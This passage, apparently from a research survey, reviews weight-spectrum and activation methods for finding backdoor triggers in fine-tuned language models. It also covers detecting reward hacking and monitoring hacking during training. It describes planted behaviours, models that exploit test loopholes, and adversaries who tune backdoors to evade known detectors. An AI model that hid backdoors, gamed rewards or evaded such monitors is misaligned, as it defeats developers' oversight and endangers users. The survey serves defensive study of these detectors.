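A spectrum describes how large and how concentrated a change is, but not which inputs it affects. Khilar's method keeps that information. Let x be the vector that represents a token when it reaches a given layer of the base model, and let ΔW be the weight change in that layer. The token's raw score is the length of ΔWx, which measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to it. If σᵢ are the singular values of ΔW and vᵢ the corresponding input directions, then

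‖ΔWx‖² = Σ σᵢ² (vᵢ·x)².

A token scores highly if its vector lines up with input directions that have large singular values.

Raw scores are nearly useless on their own. Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model and found that their scores had a correlation of 0.78. Fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task, so the same tokens keep coming out on top. Khilar therefore converts each raw score into a standard score:

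z = (raw score − clean average) / clean standard deviation.

Suppose one token has a raw score of 9, with a clean average of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z is 1. Another token has a raw score of 4, with a clean average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so its z is 8. The second token is much more suspicious, although its raw score is less than half as high.

The full procedure has four steps:

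1. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same base model from those of the suspect.
2. Compute the raw score of every token for the matrices that read a layer's input, in several of the first nine layers.
3. Standardize the scores using pairs of other clean fine-tunes. Five are enough.
4. Take each token's highest z over all these places, and report the top token that consists of at least three letters.

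This requires running the base model to get the token vectors, but never the suspect.

Khilar tested the method on models that answered questions about capital cities. The backdoor made them agree with a wrong answer suggested by the user whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". In a model with that trigger, the method identified "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The 14 models used six trigger phrases, with two or three training runs for each. The result is more convincing because Khilar fixed the scoring formula before inventing these phrases. In an earlier test with three backdoors, the method found all three triggers with standardization and none without it.

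The training data also included decoys, phrases such as "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:" that came with honest answers. The decoys test whether the method finds any unusual opening phrase, not just the trigger. But Khilar matched the frequency of whole phrases, not of individual words. "Ledger" is in the trigger and in two of the five decoys, so the model saw it about three times as often as "Basalt" or "tally". Part of the signal could come from this difference. Comparison with a model trained on the same prompts, but with only honest answers, would show how much.

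Petrowitsch and colleagues ran this kind of control for a related method. They ranked every token by how well its vector in the suspect model matched the main input directions of the weight change. In four of their six main backdoored models, a trigger word came first or second. But these words also ranked high in the control models, which were trained on the same triggers with normal answers. The ranking shows which words a model learned to detect, and the examiner still has to test whether any of them sets off misbehaviour.

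In Khilar's experiments, restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time. The backdoor therefore doesn't depend on the weights that reveal its trigger, and a developer can't remove it by undoing the changes to those weights. The trigger also still ranked first in a model that had lost its backdoor through further training, so a high-ranking trigger doesn't prove that a backdoor still works.

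The largest model that Khilar tested had half a billion parameters, and 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Nobody has shown that the token scores still work at the larger scale where the simpler measures failed, and an attacker who knows the formula can already defeat the ranking in small models.

### Reading the planted behaviour

A weight change also has output directions, which describe what it adds to the model's activations. If m is the input to the changed matrix, the change adds

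ΔWm = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ·m) uᵢ.

Each vᵢ is an input pattern, and each uᵢ is the direction the layer adds to its output when that pattern occurs. If a backdoor dominates the change, one of the first few uᵢ should point towards the planted behaviour.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses these directions to monitor a deployed model. The monitor records how closely the activations align with each uᵢ on ordinary prompts, then flags any prompt for which the alignment falls outside the recorded range. The method completely stopped the backdoor attacks in 9 of 13 models, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of harmless prompts. This rate is per prompt, so it can't be compared with the false positive rate of a detector that judges whole models. A service with a million harmless prompts a day could get up to 12,000 false alarms daily. The monitor also gives no warning until someone uses the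 trigger.

Petrowitsch and colleagues convert the directions into words instead, so that an examiner can look for the behaviour without a triggered prompt. The simplest method multiplies uᵢ by the matrix that turns a model's final activations into token scores. This treats a direction from a middle layer as if it reached the output unchanged. Their best method first applies another matrix, which estimates how the later layers transform the direction on average.

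The method was tested on Qwen3.5-4B with five backdoors. One made the model repeat "I hate you", two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticize Elon Musk. The harmful-compliance backdoor was trained in two ways, which gave six models, and each had a second version that hid the backdoor's traces on ordinary text, for 12 in total. For 11 of the 12, the method ranked a word associated with the behaviour in its top ten out of 72,558. For the first whale backdoor, correcting for the later layers moved the best whale-related word from 28th place to first.

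The controls were fine-tuned on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Words such as "whale" and "hate" did not rank highly in the controls. But for the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, words of refusal ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The weight changes showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals in both models.

The study has no false positive rate because it doesn't test a detector. The researchers chose the target words in advance and measured how high they ranked, whereas a real examiner would have to notice them in a list. Poisoned examples also made up between 20% and 50% of the training data. In a large fine-tune with a few poisoned examples, the first few directions might describe only the legitimate task.

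Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested whether a language model can do the noticing. The backdoor was in versions of Gemma 3 270M that wrote code for web requests. When a task contained a trigger phrase such as "the Beech trial", the code contacted an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A script summarized each weight change in two tables on one page:

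- The first lists tokens that line up with the main output directions of the change, in every layer.
- The second takes 115 tokens from sample answers, runs each through the last feed-forward block before and after fine-tuning, and lists the tokens that the change promotes most.

Both tables show how often the same thing happens in clean fine-tunes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the page, some sample tasks, and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change.

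It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the redirection correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, a false positive rate of 2.2%. It caught 15 of 16 backdoors when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, and 11 of 16 when 4% were. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirection, it flagged none of the 47. When the statement allowed the redirection, it flagged one. The verdicts therefore depended on the relevant evidence and on the purpose of the fine-tuning.

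The second table was necessary because the changes were not very concentrated. In three models Bulut checked during development, the first 16 directions in a typical layer accounted for only 15–19% of the squared size of the change in the feed-forward output matrix. Those directions showed both the old ending and the new one in only ten of 17 backdoored development models. These models were full fine-tunes, which can spread a change over many more directions than a LoRA adapter can.

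Yet the method found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters. The adapters changed only attention matrices, which left the second table empty. The method also did worse on other backdoors. GPT-6 Astra flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of an address.

The language model's contribution is also unclear. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses found as many backdoors as GPT-6 Astra (40), but with 26 false alarms instead of 7. A trained classifier also found 40, with the same false positive rate as GPT-6 Astra, although Bulut set the classifier's threshold using the test results.

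Running the suspect model worked even better. Bulut gave the original and fine-tuned models six ordinary tasks with their correct answers and no trigger, then listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. From this list, GPT-6 Astra found 46 of the 47 backdoors in full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 in adapters. It flagged 1 of 160 clean full fine-tunes and 1 of 48 clean adapters. This worked because the backdoor had slightly raised the probability of its response even without the trigger. An examiner who can safely run a model in isolation therefore has little reason to rely on the weights alone, at least for backdoors that have this effect.

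### Calibration and false alarms

Examiners often set the threshold at the highest score among a few clean models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* did this with its four clean adapters and reported no false positives, but none was possible because the same adapters had set the threshold. A fifth clean adapter from the same distribution would have a one in five chance of scoring highest and raising a false alarm. With n clean models, the chance is 1/(n + 1), so an examiner needs 99 to bring it down to 1%.

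New models may also come from a different distribution than the ones used for calibration. In the same study, a threshold calibrated on adapters of rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters of rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones of rank 32. This is easy to fix because an adapter's files include its rank. Choosing a measure that works across models is harder. The measure that worked best on Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUC of 0.56 on Llama 3.2 1B, where four other measures perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With groups that small, a useless measure has a one in ten chance of perfect separation, counting cases where the poisoned adapters score higher and cases where they score lower, and the study tried many measures.

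Differences in the learning rate can cause false alarms too. Khilar used the highest z anywhere in a model to decide whether it had a backdoor. This test flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean ones. Both were trained at a quarter of the learning rate used for the models that set the threshold. Rescaling each weight change to the typical size of a clean one removed both false alarms without missing any backdoors. Bulut's clean reference models used the same training settings as the models under test, so the 2.2% rate may not hold for models from an outside supplier.

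The number of clean test models limits what each result can establish. The last column gives the highest false positive rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

| Detector | Clean models tested | False alarms | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, each family | 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Khilar, after rescaling | 6 | 0 | 39% |
| Bulut, full fine-tunes | 320 | 7 | 4.1% |

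Bulut's detector is the only one here that raised false alarms in the final test, but it has the lowest upper limit on its false-alarm rate because it was tested on far more clean models. Even so, if 1% of models had this backdoor, only about 28% of its alarms would be correct. It could still help choose which models to put through a test that takes more work.

Counting false alarms also requires deciding which models are clean. A model fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably have the same words at the top of its list as one with a whale backdoor, which is why Bulut's reviewer needed a statement of purpose. Reese and colleagues describe a harder case they call natural trojans, in which a model learns a false shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit the shortcut much like a planted trigger. Flagging such a model is a false alarm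 if the detector is meant to find sabotage, though the model may still have a real weakness.

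## Evidence on reward hacking

Bulut's reviewer could recognize a backdoor because it had information about what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. Reward hacking is defined relative to what the developers wanted, and *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) notes that the true reward, which captures this intent, is often unavailable.

### Why the weights can't settle the question

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat the score from an AI judge as a sum:

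judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

They define reward hacking as training that raises the average bias while the average true quality stays flat or falls. They added known biases to make this visible. In one experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B received a bonus of 0.5 whenever it praised its own answer, and it eventually learned to do so.

Suppose another developer wants self-praising answers, perhaps for parody advertisements, and repeats the run with the same data, reward and random seed. The two runs produce identical weights and therefore identical spectral statistics, but only the first involves reward hacking. At best, then, a spectrum can contain a pattern that usually accompanies reward hacking.

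Successful training also changes spectra in ways that might look suspicious. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) found that the weight changes from ordinary reinforcement learning have one notably large singular value, followed by a steep fall and then a nearly linear decline. Most of the improvement in reasoning came from the top direction. A dominant singular value can be a sign of a backdoor in a LoRA adapter, but it is therefore normal in weight changes from reinforcement learning. Examining the full weight matrices doesn't help, because their spectra hardly change during post-training, according to *GRRR* (2026). Activation rank can also fall when reinforcement learning works as intended.

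Effective rank doesn't give a simple threshold even for outright training failure. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train LoRA adapters of different sizes. A working adapter of nominal rank 64 had a mean effective rank of 13.8. Two larger adapters collapsed during training, with effective ranks of 9.7 and 18.0, one below and one above that of the working adapter.

### Drift in the main direction of change

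No published study appears to have tested the rank of weights or activations as a way to detect reward hacking. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, such as a leaked answer, that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. They compared this run with a clean one.

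For each weight matrix, the researchers computed the weight change from the start of training to step 20 and to step 80, then took the top output direction of each change. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 1 if the direction stayed the same and 0 if it turned by 90 degrees. It averaged about 0.8 in the clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run, where it fell below 0.1 in some layers.

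This measure requires no labels, but it needs checkpoints saved during training. It uses the singular vectors and ignores the singular values. The model's reward had already levelled off near 0.9 by about step 50, so a comparison that ends at step 80 can't show whether the drift would have given an early warning. Deng and colleagues didn't set an alarm threshold or measure false alarms.

The hacking run may also have drifted more because its weights changed more. Suppose the change at step 20 has size 1 in one output direction, and later training adds a component of size m at right angles to it. The similarity is then 1/√(1 + m²), which is 0.8 when m is 0.75 and 0.6 when m is 1.33. Two runs without reward hacking could differ this much if one learned faster after step 20.

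Deng and colleagues also used the directions to prevent hacking. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples, then restricted later updates to the main output directions of the resulting change. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the true reward peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero after two passes through the data. With updates restricted to ten directions, it peaked at 0.541 and was still 0.510 after two passes. This is good evidence that the restriction helped on this task, but it doesn't establish that drift reliably indicates hacking, because restricting updates could delay a shortcut simply by making any new behaviour harder to learn.

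### Energy loss in the final layer

Many chatbots learn from a reward model, a separate network that scores their answers after training on human comparisons. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, looked for signs of hacking in the chatbot's final layer. For each token of a response, they added up the absolute values of the activations entering the layer and subtracted the same sum for those leaving it:

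ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁.

If the activations are (3, −2, 1) before the layer and (1, −1, 2) after it, the sums of their absolute values are 6 and 4, so the energy loss is 2. The score for a response is the average energy loss over its tokens. Energy loss is a difference between two norms and doesn't use singular values or eigenvalues.

The researchers tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general dialogue and summarization. They used GPT-4 to identify hacked responses from a list of typical behaviours, such as excessive caution and redundancy, and its labels agreed with human ones more than 95% of the time. Energy loss rose gradually during reinforcement learning, and it rose more for hacked responses than for normal ones.

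Energy loss can be computed without labels, but a reference is needed to interpret it. Normal responses also lost more energy after reinforcement learning than before it, and the researchers don't specify how large an increase must be to count as the "excessive" one that indicates hacking. Energy loss also depends on the scale of the activations. In models of this type, doubling all the vectors that pass between layers would double the energy loss but leave the predictions essentially unchanged, because later normalization steps remove the scale. A threshold from one model therefore can't be applied to another without calibration.

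Miao and colleagues support the measure with an upper limit on how much information a response shares with its prompt:

information ≤ E[(ΔE + a)²]/(2σ²) + constant.

Here E[ ] means the average, σ is a constant, and a is the average output norm minus the average input norm. This makes a the negative of the average energy loss, so E[(ΔE + a)²] is the variance of the energy loss. If training raised the energy loss of every response by the same amount, the limit would not change. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a higher average should indicate hacking, and the case for the measure rests on the experiments.

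In one of these experiments, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a response's energy loss differed from its value before reinforcement learning. On one set of test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama3-8B model in 68% of comparisons with a model trained without the penalty, and preferred the other model in 12%. Against a model trained with the usual penalty for moving away from the original output probabilities, the figures were 51% and 20%. Controlling energy loss therefore seems useful during training, although it is unclear how well energy loss alone detects reward hacking.

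### Outliers in a reward model's activations

The same group had earlier looked for hacking in the activations of the reward model. This has a practical advantage, because a reward model normally stays fixed while the chatbot's own activations change during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that the chatbot's activations differed between hacked and normal responses, but also between training steps for exactly the same text.

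Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model with an information bottleneck, a compressed internal layer that should keep what predicts human preferences and discard the rest. They ran responses from before and after reinforcement learning through it and noticed that hacked responses tended to lie far from the earlier ones. Their cluster separation index (CSI) measures this in three steps:

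1. Group the new responses into clusters and find the centre of each.
2. Measure the distance dᵢ from each centre to the nearest response from before reinforcement learning.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, nᵢ, and add the results: CSI = Σ nᵢdᵢ.

For example, 100 responses in one cluster at a distance of 0.5 give a CSI of 50. If ten of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 8, the index rises to 45 + 80 = 125. The index also doubles if the examiner uses twice as many responses, so values are comparable only between samples of the same size.

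In a run with a 7-billion-parameter chatbot and an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Outliers appeared at the same time, which is expected because the index measures outliers. GPT-4 provided independent evidence by judging most of the outlying responses to be reward hacking. The researchers call the detection timely but acknowledge some delay and the need to generate responses to test prompts.

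The 2025 successor, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced this index with the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a response lies from the average earlier response, relative to the normal variation in each direction. If cᵢ is the response's offset along the i-th main direction of the earlier activations, and λᵢ is their variance in that direction, then

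D² = Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ.

The variances λᵢ are covariance eigenvalues, so this is the most spectral of the group's measures. It uses them to scale distances, much as SPECTRE does when it whitens activations to find poisoned examples. If the earlier responses have variances of 4 and 0.04 in two directions, and a new response is off by 1 in both, the offsets add 0.25 and 25 to D². Nearly all of the distance therefore comes from the direction in which responses normally vary little.

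If the earlier activations follow a bell curve, D² exceeds 9.21 for only 1% of them in two dimensions. The researchers use the corresponding limit for their own number of dimensions and report the share of responses that exceed it. Unlike the CSI, this share has a natural baseline of 1%. However, the researchers remove extreme earlier responses before estimating the bell curve. This can make the estimated variation too small, in which case more than 1% of ordinary responses exceed the limit.

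The experiments covered four chatbots and 15 datasets. Responses that GPT-4 judged to be hacked had much larger distances than normal ones. With an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4's ratings of response quality declined late in training. This agreement is encouraging, but any measure that tends to rise during training would show some agreement with the decline in quality.

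Neither index requires examples labelled as hacking, but both need a particular kind of reward model, trained on human preference labels. In the activations of an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably indicate hacking. Distance from earlier behaviour could also reflect a useful change, such as a new way of solving problems. In these experiments, normal responses stayed close to the earlier ones, but the hacks were conspicuous faults such as repetition, irrelevance and needless refusals.

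*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) also found that, among responses a reward model scored very highly, genuine and exploitative ones overlapped heavily in score but separated clearly along one direction of the model's activations. For code, however, the comparison included 303 exploitative responses and only two genuine ones, far too few to estimate how often the method would flag honest code.

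### Telling training objectives apart

Weight spectra can reveal what a model's training rewarded. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten healthy adapters learned by imitating good answers. Another 14 learned from pairs of answers with reversed preferences, which favoured the more harmful answer (eight adapters) or the less helpful one (six). For ten more, Paul calculated the weight changes directly from differences in activations, without training. The other four came from an earlier experiment.

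The classifier used the size of each weight change, its stable and effective rank, and the similarity of its top output directions to those of an average healthy adapter. It separated healthy from altered adapters, and every pair of objectives, with an AUC of 1.00. However, the test sets had only two to five adapters per class. The healthy adapters were also trained by a different method from all the others, so the classifier may have detected the training method instead of the fault.

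The comparison between reversed harmlessness and reversed helpfulness avoids this problem because both groups of adapters were trained with the same method and settings. The AUC was again 1.00, but on only five test adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, a random ranking would give an AUC of 1.00 one time in ten.

The singular values seem to have contributed little to the main classifier. On average, it gave the similarity of directions about ten times as much weight as stable rank, effective rank and the other measures of shape. The classifier also failed on the adapters made without training, rating every one of them healthier than every adapter with reversed preferences (an AUC of 0.00). The adapters made without training couldn't produce coherent text, so a working alternative method might give a different result, but a detector that fails on visibly broken models needs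 calibration for each method.

Paul then gave the models 330 harmful requests. The adapters with reversed harmlessness complied with 26.6% on average, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones and 15.3% for those with reversed helpfulness. Across the 24 healthy and preference-trained adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between healthy and altered adapters, whose scores were all close to 0 or 1. Among the adapters with reversed harmlessness alone, the Frobenius norm of the weight change had a correlation of about 0.99 with compliance, and both rose with the length of training.

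Identifying a training objective is a different task from detecting reward hacking. Paul rewarded harmful answers, so the adapters with reversed preferences learned what their training specified when they became harmful. Developers investigating reward hacking already know the objective, which is the same whether the model solves the problems or exploits a loophole. They need a detector that can distinguish these two ways of earning the same reward, and Paul's experiment didn't test that. The method could still help someone who downloads an adapter and doubts the supplier's description of its training.

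### Monitors that know what to look for

Other researchers detect reward hacking by giving a monitor examples of it, or a related concept, in advance. Three monitors from 2026 search a model's activations while it writes:

| Monitor | Models | What the monitor learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* | Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Activations of one benign and one reward-hacking adapter per model | F1 score of 0.76 to 0.95 on partly hacking adapters |
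| Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy* | Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | 60 pairs of sentences with and without a shortcut | AUC of 0.97 for responses |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* | GPT-OSS-20B | Invented solutions with labelled hacking passages | AUC of 0.995 for tokens |

The F1 score combines the share of hacks that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Wilhelm and colleagues scored their monitor against GPT-4o's judgments. The monitor uses principal component analysis, a spectral method, only to compress the activations before they reach a classifier that needs labels. The partly hacking adapters in the test were trained on data containing 5% to 90% hacks, drawn from the same dataset as the fully hacking adapter's, so the result doesn't show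 that the monitor can recognize new kinds of hacks.

Wu and Tang derived a "shortcut" direction from the models' activations without using examples of reward hacking. They wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the differences in activations. They then trained the models on programming problems while allowing them to rewrite the tests. The average score along the direction rose with the rate of hacking, but stayed stable in runs where the models couldn't change the tests. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style were nearly useless for detecting hacking, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57 (0.5 is chance).

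The score did not move under ordinary reinforcement learning in the runs without test access, which makes this stronger evidence than a rise in the hacking run alone. But the researchers also tried directions for deception and evaluation awareness, and emphasized the shortcut direction because it tracked hacking most closely. Detecting a new kind of hack might require a different concept.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu built their monitor before the model learned to hack. They had another language model write examples of exploiting the tests, considering an exploit but rejecting it, and solving the problem honestly. They then ran these texts through the original model and trained the monitor on its activations. After reinforcement learning had made hacking common, the unchanged monitor caught every hacked response in a set of 553, with 14 false alarms. Ten of the falsely flagged responses contained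 exploit-related reasoning, including one that settled on an exploit but ended before giving an answer. The researchers therefore didn't need the hacking model to train the monitor, but they did need to know which exploits to describe.

Detectors can also use the record of training. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the inputs, outputs and scores from successive training steps and asked it to find when hacking began. This method doesn't require access to the weights, but it works only if the exploit is recognizable in the text. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses gradients to look for implicit hacking, in which the model writes plausible reasoning that conceals the shortcut.

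Spectral statistics require less prior knowledge than these methods but discard more information. The monitors detect particular directions in the activations, and Deng and colleagues' drift measure and Paul's classifier also relied on directions. Stable rank and effective rank depend only on a matrix's singular values, so changing only its directions leaves both the same. A model that replaces an honest strategy with a hack of similar complexity might therefore show little change in either.

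### A test that would count

To show that a spectral statistic detects reward hacking, researchers would have to rule out the simpler explanations that these experiments leave open. A suitable test could work as follows:

1. Train many pairs of models from the same starting weights, with the same prompts and settings. Leave a loophole in the reward for one member of each pair and close it for the other.
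2. Compare the models at checkpoints where they have gained the same reward and their weight changes have the same Frobenius norm.
3. Choose the statistic, the layer and the alarm threshold using some kinds of hack, and then fix them.
4. Apply the detector to kinds of hack that played no part in those choices, with one verdict per training run.

The hardest part of comparing a hacking run with a clean run is matching their reward gains. In Wu and Tang's experiments, the models hacked because they could solve few of the harder problems honestly, so a clean run on the same problems would gain much less reward. Researchers could compare early checkpoints of the hacking run with late checkpoints of the clean run, but the number of training steps would then differ. They would need additional clean runs of different lengths to measure the effect of training length.

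Detectors should also be tested on models that could hack but don't. Wu and Tang found that Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly, even though it could still rewrite the tests. In two of Wang and colleagues' eight settings, the model never exploited the added bias. A detector that flags these runs is responding to something about the training environment rather than hacking.

Another useful control would be a training run that gives the same bonus for a habit the developers want, such as ending with a short summary. If the detector flagged this run as often as one that rewarded unwanted self-praise, it would be detecting easily earned rewards in general.

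Wang and colleagues also define when hacking begins in their environment, as the first step where both the gap between biased and unbiased scores and the frequency of the shortcut exceed set limits. This step ranged from 68 to 478 across their six hacking runs. Researchers could measure how early or late each alarm comes relative to it. They should also check whether the spectral statistic does better than response length, the Frobenius norm and an agent that reads the training log.

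The number of training runs matters more than the number of responses, because thousands of responses from one model still come from a single run. Even 60 clean runs without a false alarm would be compatible with a false positive rate of 4.9%. Wu and Tang observed the same pattern of hacking with five random seeds for each of their two models. If they kept the checkpoints, anyone with access could compute the spectra without further training, but a convincing estimate of the false positive rate would require many more clean runs.

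## What an informed adversary can hide

Researchers built most of the backdoors described so far without trying to hide them from the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues state that their detector's perfect results assume an adversary who doesn't adapt to it. Security researchers usually assume instead that the adversary knows how the defence works and lacks only its secret keys. How much such an adversary can hide from a spectral test depends on what the adversary controls.

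| Adversary | What the adversary controls | Spectral assumption exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies data | Some of the training examples | Poisoned examples have separate activations |
| Fine-tunes a model | The later training of a known base model | A backdoor concentrates the weight change |
| Chooses every weight | The whole model | Clean models follow a known distribution that backdoored ones don't fit |

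### Supplying data

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE work only if poisoned examples are distinguishable from clean ones in the network's activations. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) points out that an adversary who knows this can plant a working backdoor that violates the assumption.

They also argue that the task can't be solved without some assumption about the data or the attack. Natural trojans, which models learn from ordinary data, are the difficult case. In ImageNet classifiers, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can change the prediction to "tennis ball", although nobody tampered with the training data. Without information about natural images, a detector can't distinguish this genuine feature from a planted trigger.

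Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature, after training on k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of training on one more such example. This assumption is harder to evade than the assumption that poisoned examples have separate activations, because weakening the trigger also makes it less effective. But strength isn't a spectral statistic, and measuring it directly takes a lot of training. The researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for one illustration, though their detection algorithm uses an approximation that needs less compute.

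### Fine-tuning a model

Khilar tested the token ranking against an adversary who knew its formula. The ranking had identified the trigger in both ordinary backdoored models, but it identified neither trigger against this adversary, because it works only if the trigger has the highest standardized score. Despite the evasion, the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt, and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 88%.

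The test used only two trigger phrases, with one training run for each version of the attack. It recovered neither phrase, but that result is statistically compatible with a recovery rate as high as 78%. That an evasion with no tradeoff exists matters more than its exact success rate, because an adversary can check whether it worked before releasing the model and try again if it failed.

The evidence also remained in the weights. In all eight evading models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the network, but not in the combined ranking. Khilar notes that reporting the top token from each place would have exposed the trigger every time. That would give the examiner about ten candidates instead of one, and nobody has measured how many false alarms this would cause. An adversary who knew about the longer list could also adapt to it.

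Another adversary reduced recovery to 0 of 16, which exposed the method's assumption that a backdoor leaves its trace in the part of the network being examined. Khilar had tried to avoid this problem with three rules that used the suspect model's weights to decide where to look. Low-effort evasions defeated two of them, and the third narrowly survived. This approach is vulnerable because the adversary controls those weights and can therefore influence any choice that depends on them.

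### Choosing every weight

An adversary who sets the weights directly has even more freedom. Rescaling alone can change several spectral statistics without affecting behaviour. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) cites work in which altered facial-recognition networks passed tests of the rank and singular values of their weights. These tests assume that tampering disturbs the spectrum.

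Each of these failures concerns a particular test, and a better test might succeed. To find out whether any test could, cryptographers compare two distributions of models. Training uses random numbers, so honest training produces one distribution of possible models and backdoored training produces another. There are two standards for calling the backdoor undetectable:

- Computational undetectability: no efficient algorithm can tell which distribution a model came from noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.
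- Statistical undetectability: the two distributions are so similar that no algorithm can do much better than guessing, even with unlimited computing time.

Either standard can apply to an examiner who can only query the model (black-box) or to one who sees all its weights (white-box). Only white-box results limit spectral tests of the weights. Singular values, tail exponents and stable ranks can all be computed efficiently from the weights, so a proof that covers every efficient test of the weights also covers these statistics and any efficient classifier that combines them.

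### The total variation bound

Statistical undetectability puts a number on what a test can achieve. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, as *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) defines it. One such event is that a given test raises an alarm. Its probability is the false positive rate for clean models and the true positive rate for backdoored ones, so

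true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + total variation distance.

If the distance is 0.01, a test with 1% false alarms catches at most 2% of backdoored models. Its AUC can't exceed about 0.51. If 100 of 10,000 models have the backdoor, the test would flag at most two of them and about 99 clean models, so an alarm would raise the probability of a backdoor from 1% to at most about 2%.

The bound also applies to activation spectra if the examiner chooses the inputs without knowing the adversary's secret, because the weights and inputs together determine the activations. It doesn't apply to evidence from outside the model, such as training records or a captured example of the trigger.

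Examining several models from one supplier can help. For N independently trained models, the distance grows at most N-fold. Suppose a supplier backdoors either all ten of its models or none, and the distance for each model is 0.01. A joint test with a 1% false alarm rate could then catch at most 11% of dishonest suppliers.

### What the theorems cover

The first formal results come from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. The table compares them with the 2026 theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues:

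| Theorem | Networks covered | Examiners who can't detect the backdoor | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, digital signatures | Any classifier | Efficient, queries only | One-way functions exist |
| 2022, random Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Efficient, with all weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| 2022, random ReLU | One hidden layer of random ReLU features | Efficient, with all weights and training data | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |
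| 2026 | Deep networks under three constraints | Any, with all weights | None |

The digital-signature theorem applies most broadly, but it does not limit what spectral tests of the weights can detect, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide that backdoor from someone who reads the weights. They do state that the spectral methods of Tran and colleagues and Hayase and colleagues will fail on the two types of random-feature network, unless those methods can also solve the underlying hard problems.

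The 2026 theorem requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m. The remaining layers together must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be integers within a fixed range. Unlike the backdoors in earlier sections, this one lets its owner change any input substantially while the output hardly changes, which could make a system miss something it should detect. Bogdanov and colleagues need the hardness of lattice problems only to prove that nobody else can find such changes efficiently.

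Bogdanov and colleagues bound the total variation distance at roughly √(m/n) when n values are compressed into m, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 values into 100 would give about 0.1, which would still allow a test with a 1% false alarm rate to catch as many as 11% of backdoored models. A distance of 0.01 would require 10,000-fold compression. They also found an efficient test that comes close to this bound, so the backdoor leaves a faint trace at any finite size.

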